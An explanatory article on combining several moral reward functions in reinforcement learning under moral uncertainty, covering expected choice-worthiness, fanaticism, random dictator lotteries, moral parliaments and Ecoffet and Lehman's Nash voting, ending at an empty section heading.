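# Nash Voting and Variance Voting: Combining Reward Functions under Moral Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning

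## Several reward functions, one agent, no common scale

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what one ought to do that remains even when all the relevant facts are known. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the case of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She may know exactly what the nets would do but not whether she is obliged to buy them, because she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers are. Catholic theologians argued over similar questions centuries ago, but the modern literature is small. In 2020 MacAskill and his co-authors counted one book and fewer than twenty articles that treat the subject at length.

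Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it a numerical reward for what it does, so a designer who wanted ethical behaviour could write a moral theory as the reward function. The designer would still have to choose a theory, and that choice may have no definite answer. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) therefore proposed that the agent carry several theories at once, each with its own reward function and degree of belief. They offered two rules for combining the theories into a single decision, Nash voting and variance voting, because simply adding up the rewards goes wrong when the theories do not share a unit. The final version of the paper was published at the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021).

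### The formal set-up

The standard model of a reinforcement-learning problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The Q-value of an action, written $Q(s,a)$, is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on.

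Ecoffet and Lehman keep the states, actions and probabilities but replace the single reward with one choice-worthiness function $W_i(s,a,s')$ for each theory $i$. This function gives the moral value, according to that theory, of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and ending up in state $s'$. Their running examples are a utilitarianism that counts the people harmed and a deontology that penalises only what the agent itself does wrong, such as causing harm or lying. Each theory has a credence $C_i$, the degree of belief in it, and the credences sum to 1. The designer sets them in advance, based on personal conviction or a survey of the people affected, and the agent does not revise them.

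Each theory then has its own Q-value:

$$Q_i(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N}\gamma_i^{k}\,W_i(s_{t+k},a_{t+k},s_{t+k+1})\;\middle|\;s_t=s,\;a_t=a,\;\pi\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $\gamma_i$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Ecoffet and Lehman use short episodes and set $\gamma_i$ to 1 throughout. Most importantly, $\pi$ is the policy the agent actually follows, a compromise between all the theories, not the policy that would be best according to theory $i$ alone.

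Suppose the agent could save five people from a trolley by pushing a large man in front of it, but must first lie to a guard who protects him. Utilitarianism assigns no penalty to the lie itself. If the agent will go on to push, one person is harmed, and the utilitarian Q-value of lying is −1. If deontological considerations will prevail at the second step and the agent will not push, five people are harmed, and the Q-value is −5. Calculating the Q-value as if the agent would follow utilitarianism at every later step would always give −1, which is too high whenever the agent will not push.

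Philosophical work on moral uncertainty mostly treats options as whole outcomes, such as saving a life. But a robot saves a life through hundreds of small joint movements, and each movement has moral value only through what it leads to.

The set-up also assumes that every theory assigns numbers, and that the sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful. Some moral theories seem only to rank actions, or only to forbid some of them. Ecoffet and Lehman answer that one can often turn a ranking into numbers, for instance with a Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place in the ranking. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) avoids the assumption. In its Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process, a theory may evaluate a step with a number or with true or false, and the designer ranks the theories, with ties allowed, instead of assigning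 them credences as Ecoffet and Lehman do.

Their example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simple version, if Hal waits, he has a 0.6 probability of dying in each of the two hours before his resupply. If he steals, both live with probability 0.6, Hal alone dies with probability 0.15, Carla alone with 0.15, and both with 0.1. A utilitarian count that scores each death as −10 gives stealing an expected value of −5 and waiting out both hours −8.4. Under an absolute rule against theft, stealing is wrong at any odds. Hal steals if the utilitarian count ranks above the rule and waits if it ranks below. If the two tie, the planner evaluates each plan in hindsight from each possible outcome and picks the one with the lowest probability of well-founded regret, weighted by the number of objections to each outcome.

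Ranking the theories avoids the problem of units because it never adds one theory's numbers to another's. But when the higher-ranked theory favours one plan, that plan wins however much is at stake according to the lower-ranked theory, and a designer who leans 60 to 40 between the two has no way to express that. The designer could express it with credences, but would then have to decide what to multiply them by.

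### Adding the rewards up

The natural first idea is to treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, with credence as the probability and choice-worthiness as the payoff. This is maximising expected choice-worthiness, or MEC. In reinforcement learning it needs only one line, a combined reward that any ordinary training algorithm can maximise:

$$R(s,a,s')=\sum_i C_i\,W_i(s,a,s')$$

MacAskill and colleagues explain that when a theory specifies only how differences between options compare, its choice-worthiness function can be multiplied by any positive constant, and shifted by any constant, and still represent the same theory, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. This is a problem for MEC, because its answer can depend on which constants are chosen.

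In the classic trolley problem, a trolley is about to hit $X$ people, and the agent can switch it to a side track where it will hit one bystander. Utilitarianism gives −1 for switching and −$X$ for doing nothing. Deontology gives −1 for switching, because the agent then causes the harm, and 0 for doing nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman also define a "boosted" deontology, which is the same theory in units one-tenth the size, so it gives −10 for switching and 0 for doing nothing.

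With equal credences and $X=5$, the first version yields a sum of −1 for switching against −2.5 for doing nothing, so the agent switches. With the boosted version the sums are −5.5 and −2.5, and the agent stands still. Nobody has changed their mind about anything. More generally, if $b$ is the size of the deontological penalty and $c$ the credence in utilitarianism, MEC switches only when

$$c>\frac{b}{b+X-1}$$

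For five people on the track, that is a credence above 0.2 when $b$ is 1 and above about 0.71 when $b$ is 10. Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents on both versions, and their behaviour shifted with the penalty, but the variance-voting agent behaved the same at both scales.

Some theories can perhaps be put on a common scale. Two forms of utilitarianism that both count people harmed, for example, have a unit in common. But Ecoffet and Lehman ask the reader to compare a utilitarianism of pleasure and pain with a Kantian ethics concerned with whether the agent uses people merely as means, and it is hard to say what would count as an exchange rate between the two. MacAskill and his co-authors allow for both situations by defending MEC as the default and departing from it where the expectation is not well defined. Similarly, Ecoffet and Lehman first use MEC to merge comparable theories into one "virtual"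 theory, a step that can itself affect the outcome, and then put only the remaining, incomparable theories to a vote.

### When a shared scale is not enough

MEC has a second problem, which persists even if everyone agrees on the units. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a firefighter robot in a burning building. One person has collapsed in the room on the right. Four people are listed as living in the room on the left, and the robot estimates a 50% chance that they are home. It has time for only one room. Under its utilitarian theory, the left room is worth −1 and the right room −2, since going left saves two people in expectation. Under its deontological theory, helping the visible person in danger is an almost absolute obligation, so the left room is worth −10,000 and the right room −1,000.

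The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in deontology. MEC gives

- left room: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99
- right room: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98

and the robot goes right, on the strength of a theory in which it barely believes. To send it left on these numbers, the credence in deontology would have to fall below 1 in 9,001.

Philosophers call this fanaticism, and Szabo and his co-authors gave it what they present as its first formal definition. A group of theories is dominant if the overall ranking of actions matches the ranking those theories would produce alone and differs from the ranking the remaining theories would produce. A rule is $k$-fanatical if, for any initial set of theories and actions, one can add new theories with a total credence of at most $k$ that become dominant. MEC is $k$-fanatical for every $k$ between 0 and 0.5, a property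 they call "Pascalian", after Pascal's wager. The proof relies on making the gaps between a new theory's values large enough to outweigh all the other theories, however small its credence.

Szabo and colleagues propose two replacements from robust statistics. For each action, the trimmed mean excludes the theories with the lowest and highest values, up to a credence of $k$ at each end, and averages the rest. With $k=0.1$, the robot drops its deontological theory, compares −1 with −2, and goes left. This rule resists fanaticism only by theories with a combined credence of up to $k$. The weighted median is not fanatical at any level, but it ignores stakes. If a single theory holds more than half the credence, the median follows it, even if the result is catastrophic according to every other theory. With two theories, this means the more credible one always decides. For this reason, they lean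 towards moderate trimming.

These rules do not solve the problem of missing units. Trimming requires deciding which theory gives an action its lowest value, which means comparing a utilitarian −1 with a deontological −10,000 and treating the second as lower. Szabo and colleagues therefore assume that all theories share a scale.

### Proportional Say and the tests for a rule

For theories without a common scale, Ecoffet and Lehman use a principle they call Proportional Say, under which a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the scale of its values. They picture an electorate in which each theory has a share of the voters equal to its credence, with votes calculated from the theory's values. Several formulas fit this description, and they do not all behave alike.

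Szabo and colleagues argue that large differences in magnitude can be part of what a theory holds, citing the ban on torture in international law, which no consequence may override. On that view, a rule that scales deontology down to the same size as utilitarianism discards something true about deontology. This objection to Proportional Say has force if there is a fact about how the two theories compare. Otherwise, the −10,000 carries no information about their relative importance, and Proportional Say looks like the fairer default. So the disagreement is over how often moral theories are comparable, which trolley experiments cannot settle.

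Ecoffet and Lehman judge voting rules by further properties. Three come from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many preferences into one decision. *Non-dictatorship* requires that the outcome not just follow one theory picked in advance. *Pareto* requires that the agent never choose an action if there is another available action that every theory prefers. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA, requires that adding an option the agent does not choose leave its choice unchanged. For example, if the agent would switch the trolley, it should still do so when given the extra option of pressing a button that it would not press.

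*Stakes sensitivity* means that a theory has more influence over a decision when more is at stake according to that theory. In the classic trolley problem with $X=1$, utilitarianism ranks both options equally, so any nonzero credence in deontology should be enough to keep the agent from switching. As $X$ grows, less credence in utilitarianism should be needed to justify the switch.

A rule capable of *compromise* can choose an action that ranks first under no theory but is acceptable under all of them. A rule is *robust to theory individuation* if its choices do not depend on how theories are counted. For example, an agent with credence 0.6 in utilitarianism should act exactly like an agent with credence 0.3 in each of two identical copies of it.

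MEC satisfies all of these properties except Proportional Say. Each option's sum depends on that option alone, which gives IIA. If every theory scores A above B, A also has the higher weighted sum, which gives Pareto. Splitting a theory in two leaves the sum unchanged, larger stakes count for more, and a middling option can win. But the failure on Proportional Say is serious enough to motivate a search for alternatives. Any replacement must work without the common units that made the other properties easy to satisfy, and Arrow's impossibility theorem limits how many of these properties a voting rule can satisfy together.

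The Pareto result assumes that a theory has the same credence whichever action is under consideration. Szabo and Modgil (2025) drop this assumption in *Accounting for Context*, arguing that belief in a theory should vary with how well an agent can apply it in a given situation. Their firefighter robot is now in a hospital in a blockaded country, with scarce insulin burning in the left room and an unconscious patient in the right. Whether the insulin will save lives depends on how long the blockade lasts, which a small robot in a hurry cannot predict well, so they give utilitarianism a reliability factor of 0.1 for the left room. Multiplying credence by reliability and normalizing changes the initial credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology to about 0.13 and 0.87 for that room. Taking the smaller of credence and reliability, instead of multiplying them, gives 0.2 and 0.8. The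 credences for the right room do not change.

When credences differ by action, MEC can choose an action that every theory ranks below the same alternative. In an example from Szabo and Modgil, two forms of utilitarianism both prefer the left room to the right, one by 1 to 0 and the other by 4 to 3. The credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room but 0.13 and 0.87 for the right. The left room therefore scores 2.2 and the right 2.61, so the robot goes right. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the total, and do not think it is necessarily a fault. A designer might disagree, since it is hard to explain why a robot did what none of its moral theories recommended. Ecoffet and Lehman's rules do not have this problem because their credences do not vary by action.

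### Four trolley problems

Ecoffet and Lehman built four small gridworlds to test how the rules behave. A gridworld is an environment made of square tiles, on which the agent moves one step at a time. In each, a trolley rolls to the right towards $X$ people. If the agent is standing on the switch tile when the trolley reaches the fork, the trolley turns onto the side track. Some versions add a large man whom the agent can push onto the rails, a guard who protects him, or a "doomsday" tile that harms a great many people.

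| Dilemma | What happens | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Switch, trolley hits 1 | −1 | −1 |
| | Nothing, trolley hits $X$ | −$X$ | 0 |
| Double | Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| | Switch, trolley hits 2 | −2 | −1 |
| | Nothing, trolley hits $X$ | −$X$ | 0 |
| Guard | Lie to the guard | 0 | −0.5 |
| | Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| | Nothing, trolley hits $X$ | −$X$ | 0 |
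| Doomsday | Switch, trolley hits 1 | −1 | −1 |
| | Nothing, trolley hits $X$ | −$X$ | 0 |
| | Trigger doomsday | −300 | −10 |

The classic problem tests stakes sensitivity, since $X$ changes the stakes for utilitarianism but not for deontology. The double problem tests compromise. Utilitarianism favours pushing the large man whenever $X$ is above 1, deontology always favours doing nothing, and switching is second best for both once $X$ exceeds 2. Under deontology, the push scores −4 and the switch −1, which matches the common view that using a person to stop the trolley is worse than redirecting it onto someone.

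In the guard problem, payoffs add up over two steps. Lying and then pushing has a total payoff of -4.5 under deontology and leaves one person harmed. Lying and then not pushing has a payoff of -0.5 under deontology and saves nobody, so a sensible rule should never produce it. The doomsday problem adds an option that both theories rank last to the classic problem, to test independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

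In every experiment, Ecoffet and Lehman drew $X$ between 1 and 10 and trained each variant once, for 10 million steps. They then plotted the trained agent's choice at every combination of 300 credences and 300 values of $X$, most of which were not whole numbers of people. The decision boundary is the line where the choice changes, and most of their claims are about its shape. If it is flat, the same credence tips the decision at every $X$, so the rule is insensitive to stakes.

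Each variant was run only once, so the results don't show how much the boundary would vary between runs. Training was also sometimes unstable. In those cases, the authors chose for the main text the plot that in their own "subjective assessment" best represented the equilibrium, rather than the one from the end of training. The supplement includes all 20 plots for each unstable experiment. Instability affected Nash voting far more than variance voting, which was unstable only on the guard problem, so the exact shapes of some Nash boundaries deserve less trust than the other results.

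I would matter more if the experiments were the only support for the claims.

The payoffs are simple enough that a reader can work out many of the boundaries by hand, as with the MEC threshold above. In those cases, the trained agents mainly confirm that the algorithms behave as calculated.

The larger limits are in the design of the experiments, which use toy worlds with a handful of tiles and a few moves. Each experiment includes only two theories at a time, so it can't show how a voting rule works when theories form coalitions, or when a small third theory tips the balance between two large ones. The experimenters also set the moral values by hand, whereas a real system would have to recognise a lie or an injury before it could score one. Ecoffet and Lehman called for tests in richer environments, and suggested adapting existing video games to record harm to bystanders or broken promises.

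Those results date from 2021, and a replication or a larger test is hard to find. Neither Szabo and colleagues nor Kolker and colleagues reran the trolley experiments. Szabo's group cites the work as a practical setting for their theorems, and Kolker's group cites it as a contrast to their own planner, which they tested on the insulin case.

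## Random dictator: drawing one theory by lot

Arrow's theorem covers deterministic rules, which always turn the same preferences into the same choice. A rule that uses chance can get around it. The best known is random dictator: draw one theory by lot, giving theory $i$ a probability of $C_i$, and do what that theory likes best. If every theory has a single favourite, the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

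$$P(a\mid s)=\sum_{i\,:\,a=\arg\max_{a'}Q_i(s,a')}C_i$$

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. In the classic trolley problem with several people on the track, it switches 60% of the time and does nothing the other 40%. A single theory settles each decision, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the rule still satisfies Arrow's non-dictatorship condition, because no theory is fixed as the dictator in advance.

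### What Gibbard proved

Voters can often gain by misreporting what they want, for instance by voting for a tolerable front-runner instead of a favourite who can't win. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately showed that a voting rule without chance can prevent this only by making one voter a dictator or by limiting the outcome to two fixed options. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) asked whether adding chance helps. He considered rules that take a ranking without ties from each voter and give each option a probability of winning. Such a rule is strategy-proof if no voter can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking.

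One of his examples is random dictator, which draws one ballot at random and chooses its top option. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. He proved that every strategy-proof rule is a lottery over rules in which either only one voter's ballot has any effect or only two fixed options can win.

Drawing pairs of options is flawed because everyone may rank both below a third. Gibbard credits the economist Hugo Sonnenschein with the result that, with three or more options, a strategy-proof rule that never picks an option everyone ranks below another must be a lottery over dictators. *A deterministic electoral system satisfying Arrow's four conditions* (Sewell, 2025) explains that random dictator is the only such rule that also treats all voters alike. Ecoffet and Lehman weight the electorate by credence, so giving every voter an equal chance of being dictator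 selects theory $i$ with probability $C_i$.

A theory does best by putting its real favourite at the top of its ballot, because the ballot has an effect only if it is drawn, and the agent then does whatever is at the top. This strategy-proofness matters less inside an agent than in an election, because a designer can compute a theory's Q-values instead of asking for them. It matters more if the designer trains the theories to compete for control, as in Nash voting.

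Random dictator also ignores scale, since it uses only the option each theory ranks highest. In the burning building, where MEC sent the robot right, random dictator sends it left 99% of the time. It would still do so if deontology's −10,000 for that room were −10 million.

Dividing a theory into finer versions also makes no difference under random dictator, provided the versions agree on what to do. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions of it, and 10% in egoism. A rule that follows the single most credible theory would pick egoism, because each version of utilitarianism has only 9%. Random dictator would still have a 90% chance of drawing a version of utilitarianism.

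Because the rule is unaffected by the scale of the rewards, it is also unaffected by the stakes. The agent above switches the trolley 60% of the time whether there are two people on the track or ten.

Random dictator needs a way to break ties. With one person on each track, utilitarianism ranks both options equally. If a coin flip breaks the tie, the agent switches 30% of the time, although switching is worse under deontology and no better under utilitarianism. A better fix is to use another theory to break the tie, as in Gibbard's example of a dictator whose "prime henchman" chooses among the dictator's joint favourites. The agent then never switches. However, *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of the rule to voters with ties is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker standard of strategy-proofness.

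### When every theory would rather not draw

Random dictator can never choose an action that is nobody's favourite. Ecoffet and Lehman illustrate the problem with two theories and three actions:

| | Value under theory 1 | Value under theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 |
| B | 99 | 99 |
| C | 100 | 0 |

At equal credences, the agent takes action A half the time and action C the other half, which gives each theory an expected value of 50. It never takes action B, which would give each theory 99.

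This also holds for most unequal credences. If the credence in theory 1 is $p$, the lottery has an expected value of $100p$ under theory 1 and $100(1-p)$ under theory 2. B for certain is better under both theories whenever $p$ is between 0.01 and 0.99. No common scale is needed, because the lottery is compared with B separately under each theory, in that theory's own units.

The double trolley problem has the same structure. With ten people on the main track and equal credence in utilitarianism and deontology, random dictator pushes the large man half the time and does nothing the other half. Its expected value is −5.5 under utilitarianism and −2 under deontology. Switching the trolley onto the two people is better under both theories, at −2 and −1. With these payoffs, it remains better under both for any credence in utilitarianism between 0.25 and about 0.89.

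Yet random dictator satisfies Pareto as the previous section defined it. Whichever action the agent takes, at least one theory ranks it first, so no other action is better for everyone. Before the draw, though, a guaranteed action would be better than the lottery by every theory's standards. Gibbard proved that, with three or more options, outright dictatorship is the only strategy-proof rule that never produces a lottery every voter would trade for another. His proof gives one voter a probability $\alpha$ of being dictator and a middle option worth more than $\alpha$ on a scale from 0 to 1, while for everyone else the middle option is worth more than $1-\alpha$. Ecoffet and Lehman's table is an example of this.

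### The doomsday button

Ecoffet and Lehman's more general objection is about very unlikely theories. Suppose that 99.9% of an agent's credence is in theories that abhor a certain action, such as shutting down the entire internet forever, and the remaining 0.1% is in a theory hostile to all technology, which favours it. (Their printed table gives this theory zeros throughout, but the caption and the text both say that it favours the button.) Each draw then has a 0.1% chance of pressing the button, and after $n$ independent draws the chance that the agent has pressed it is

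$$1-0.999^{\,n}$$

This reaches 50% after about 693 draws and 99% after about 4,600. A robot that drew a theory ten times a second would reach 99% in less than eight minutes.

A single draw is much less alarming. The theory with the most credence in the example, 60%, assigns −10,000 to the button and 100 to its best option, so a 0.1% chance of the button lowers the expected value under that theory by about 10 points. The danger comes from repetition, because the agent only has to press the button once and can never undo it. Random dictator prevents fanaticism in any one decision by limiting a theory's chance of control to its credence, but over a long series of decisions that limit offers almost no protection against an irreversible act.

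One could exclude every theory with a credence below some threshold, such as 1%. That would remove the button, but the rule would no longer be robust to theory individuation. A theory with a credence of 1.5% could still be drawn, but if it were split into two identical copies at 0.75% each, neither could be.

### Drawing only once

Another reply is to draw a theory once, before deployment, and have the agent always follow that theory's best policy. The total chance that the agent presses the button is then 0.1%, however many steps it takes.

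Drawing only once also keeps the agent from changing theories halfway through a plan. Suppose the agent in the guard problem drew a new theory for each of its two decisions. If it drew utilitarianism and then deontology, it would lie to the guard and then not push the large man, so the lie would be pointless. With a credence of $c$ in utilitarianism, the chance of this is $c(1-c)$, or one in four at equal credences. An agent that draws once either lies and pushes or does neither.

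Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that there would be only one draw. Many teams might deploy agents with different credences, and each agent would make its own draw. If a thousand agents each draw once, there is a 63% chance that at least one presses the button. Developers will also want to revise an agent's credences as their own views or society's change, and each revision seems to need a new draw.

Both problems would shrink if everyone used the same random number. Sewell has designed a version of random dictator that could supply one. Each voter submits a six-digit number with their ballot. The organiser adds the numbers and uses the last six digits of the sum to seed a pseudo-random number generator, which picks the winning ballot. Anyone with the ballots can rerun the calculation. As long as one other voter chooses a number at random and keeps it secret, nobody can tell which number would help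 them. If developers shared such a result, a thousand agents with the same credences would all follow the same theory, and the chance of the button being pressed would be 0.1% for all of them together. Small revisions of the credences would rarely change which theory the number selects, if the theories stay in a fixed order. But rival teams would have to agree on a list of theories and on the draw, which would be difficult.

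Even if they did, the agent would be committed to one theory for as long as it operated. Ecoffet and Lehman were drawn to moral uncertainty partly because it can curb the extreme behaviour that comes from such commitment. A single draw over policies also still never picks a compromise policy, however good.

### A lottery that can pick the middle option

Sewell had earlier worked on the compromise problem with David MacKay and Iain McLean. Their 2009 paper, *Probabilistic electoral methods, representative probability, and maximum entropy*, relaxes Gibbard's conditions to obtain a lottery that can choose a compromise and still satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, according to Ecoffet and Lehman.

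MacIver (2011), in *Maximum entropy methods for single-winner elections?*, describes a method that starts by counting, for each pair of options, the share of voters who prefer one to the other. It then looks for a probability distribution over complete rankings that matches all these shares, so that if 70% of voters prefer A to B, a ranking drawn at random places A above B 70% of the time. At least one such distribution always exists, because picking a voter at random and using their ranking produces these shares. Usually there are many, and the method takes the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out.

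In the example with actions A, B and C, the two theories disagree about every pair, so at equal credences all the shares are one half. The most spread-out distribution then gives the six rankings equal probability. If the agent takes the top action of the ranking it draws, it does B a third of the time. The expected value is about 66 under each theory, which is better than random dictator's 50 but well short of the 99 from always doing B.

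The method also weakens the doomsday objection considerably. The agent presses the button only if it draws a ranking that places the button above both other actions. The shares require the button to beat each of those actions in 0.1% of draws, but not both in the same draw, and under the maximum-entropy distribution it rarely beats both. With Ecoffet and Lehman's credences, the button's probability is about four in a million per draw. The chance that the agent has pressed it reaches 50% only after roughly 167,000 draws, though the robot that draws ten times a second makes that many in less than five hours.

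The bigger weakness is that the method uses only rankings. If B were worth 1 to each theory instead of 99, the agent would still choose it a third of the time, and each theory's expectation would fall to about 34, lower than under random dictator. Falsely ranking B last would then raise theory 1's expectation to 50, because both reported rankings would place A above B, so B could never win and the agent would choose A or C with equal probability. A designer who computes the preferences directly can prevent false rankings, but the agent would still choose B too often.

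The amount of computation is another obstacle. MacIver notes that the calculation has $N!-1$ unknowns for $N$ options. This is manageable for the four moves in a gridworld, which have 24 possible orders, but ten actions have more than 3.6 million.

### Bargaining under the threat of a lottery

Newberry and Ord keep the lottery but add a negotiation before it. They develop the moral parliament, an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its credence, and the agent does what the parliament decides. Newberry and Ord tentatively favour a procedure they call proportional-chances voting, which would be the same as random dictator if the delegates did not negotiate. The delegates may trade votes, propose new options and make deals. Each delegate then votes for one option, and each option wins with a probability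 equal to its share of the votes.

Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie, 30% that pigs matter too but clams don't, 10% that pigs and clams both matter, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden. Random dictator would give her the pie 40% of the time. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry, because most of them strongly oppose the pie and nobody strongly opposes the curry. This prediction is their judgement, since the example doesn't quantify how much is at stake under each theory.

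In the earlier table, if credences are equal and there is no deal, each side votes for its favourite and can expect 50. If both sides agree to vote for B, B is certain to win the lottery and each side gets 99. A majority would have to bargain too, because a theory with 70% of the delegates can expect only 70 without a deal, whereas under majority rule it could get 100 without one.

This arrangement does not depend on scale either. If theory 2's values are multiplied by 1,000, MEC now chooses A, with 50,000 against about 49,550 for B. The delegates still choose B because each side compares the compromise with the lottery in its own units. Newberry and Ord claim another advantage, that a parliament can reach compromises MEC would never choose on any scale. The threat of a lottery is not enough to produce such compromises. If B were worth only 40 to each side, delegates who go by expected value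 would prefer the lottery, which is worth 50.

The deal must also be binding. Suppose theory 2's delegates keep their promise to vote for B, but theory 1's delegates vote for C. The result is an even chance of B or C, which scores 49.5 under theory 2 and 99.5 under theory 1, slightly more than the 99 theory 1 would assign if both sides kept the deal. Because random dictator is strategy-proof, delegates always do best by voting for their favourite, so they have no reason to keep a promise to vote for something else.

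*Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010) solves this with two ballots. Each voter names a consensus option on one and a favourite on the other. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, a favourite ballot drawn at random determines the winner. Theory 1 can no longer gain by cheating, because withholding its consensus vote brings back the lottery and cuts its expected value from 99 to 50.

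Under this rule a single holdout can spoil the consensus. A later proposal, Heitzig and Simmons's *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, avoids that by making each voter's support conditional. A rating of 10 for an option means that the voter counts as approving it if fewer than 10% of voters do not. The new rule works out who approves what, draws one ballot, and picks the most widely approved option among those approved on that ballot. If both theories rate B at 10, everyone approves it and it wins for certain. If theory 2 backs out, half the voters do not approve B, so theory 1's approval lapses as well.

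A small group that refuses every compromise keeps its proportional chance of getting its favourite. A theory with 0.1% credence that favours pressing the doomsday button and rejects every alternative therefore still has a 0.1% chance of pressing it. Ecoffet and Lehman's objection holds in that case, but not when the theory would accept a milder option.

Newberry and Ord remove the remaining risk by having the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, then choosing the option with the most votes. Real delegates would soon notice the trick, but this parliament is imaginary, so its designer can stipulate that they never do. The expected lottery still encourages compromise, and delegates with 0.1% of the votes can no longer press the button on their own.

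When no compromise exists, though, the largest group gets everything. In the classic trolley problem, taken by itself, the delegates have no third option to agree on, so the more credible theory wins whether two people are on the track or ten. Delegates can respond to stakes only by trading votes across decisions, conceding those that matter little to them in return for support on those that matter more. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that if the parliament meets separately for each decision, it cannot make such trades, and the agent can end up with a series of choices that every theory ranks below another available series. Settling all the agent's decisions in one session avoids this problem, they note, but makes the negotiation too complex to give practical guidance. They recommend convening the parliament for decisions with non-trivial moral stakes and fairly clear options, which is workable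 for a person choosing dinner but hard to apply to a robot whose morally important acts consist of hundreds of small movements.

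## Nash voting: theories spend a budget of votes

Nash voting, the first of Ecoffet and Lehman's two rules, replaces the moral parliament's negotiations with a budget of votes. Every theory starts an episode with the same number of votes, and its voting policy determines how many to spend at each step. The policy can save votes when little is at stake for its theory. It learns when to save them by trial and error, so nobody has to write down a bargain between the theories.

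### One episode of voting

At each step, theory $i$ casts a vote $V_i(s,a)$ on every available action. The vote can be any real number, positive to support the action and negative to oppose it. The agent multiplies each vote by the theory's credence, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\sum_i C_i\,V_i(s,a)$$

Each theory's votes then use up part of its budget. In the version that Ecoffet and Lehman mainly use, the amount used is the sum of the votes' absolute values, so a vote of −2 uses as much as a vote of 2.

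The slides from Ecoffet and Lehman's conference talk work through one step of a trolley problem. Budgets start out equal, so the theories must already have done some voting:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Budget before | 3.5 | 2.1 | |
| Vote on doing nothing | 1 | −0.5 | |
| Vote on switching | −2 | 1 | |
| Cost | 3 | 1.5 | |
| Weighted vote on doing nothing | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
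| Weighted vote on switching | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Budget after | 0.5 | 0.6 | |

The agent switches. Theory 1 spent twice as much as theory 2 but lost, because spending is counted before the votes are weighted, while the weighted votes decide the outcome. Theory 1 gets no refund for losing, and a winning theory gets no refund for votes beyond what it needed.

A theory's votes can also exceed its remaining budget. Suppose theory 1 has 0.5 left and casts votes of 1 and −1 at the next step, which would use 2. The agent scales the votes down to 0.25 and −0.25. This uses up the budget, so theory 1 cannot vote again during the episode.

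A theory's credence affects only the weight of its votes. Ecoffet and Lehman considered giving more credible theories larger budgets instead, but that can change the outcome when a theory splits into two versions.

### How the theories learn to vote

How much a theory should spend depends on what the others spend, so the theories are players in a game. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Nash voting is named after this concept, which John Nash introduced for players who cannot make binding agreements. His bargaining solution, for players who can, is a separate idea. In Nash voting, a strategy is a way of spending votes, and a theory's payoff is the total choice-worthiness it assigns to the episode.

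Ecoffet and Lehman train a small neural network for each theory instead of calculating the equilibrium. The two networks train against each other with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Each network receives the contents of every tile, the number of people on the track, the credences and its theory's remaining budget. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the vote on each of the four moves (up, down, left and right), and the votes are drawn at random from those distributions. Both networks learn from the same experience at the same pace, with an update after every 4,096 steps.

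To plot the decisions, Ecoffet and Lehman turned off the randomness and used the mean votes, so the agent always did the same thing in the same situation. The networks take the credences as input and are trained on many different values, so a designer can change the credences later without retraining.

Each network is part of the other's environment, so that environment keeps changing as the network learns. Training may end in an equilibrium, but the changing environment means this is not guaranteed.

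### What a vote costs

With an absolute-value cost, Nash voting resembles cumulative voting, in which each voter distributes a fixed number of points among the candidates, but Ecoffet and Lehman also allow votes against an action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, taking a point from one candidate has the same effect as giving a point to every other candidate. With four actions, a theory that opposes only one can therefore spend 1 vote against it, while under cumulative voting it would have to spend 3, one for each of the other actions.

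The alternative is a quadratic cost, as in quadratic voting, where casting $n$ votes costs $n^2$. Four votes cost 16 on a single action but only 8 when split evenly between two, so this cost favors spreading votes across actions. Ecoffet and Lehman used the absolute-value cost for their main results because training was much more stable with it, although they say that researchers who design voting systems generally prefer the quadratic cost.

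### Two theories and a single decision

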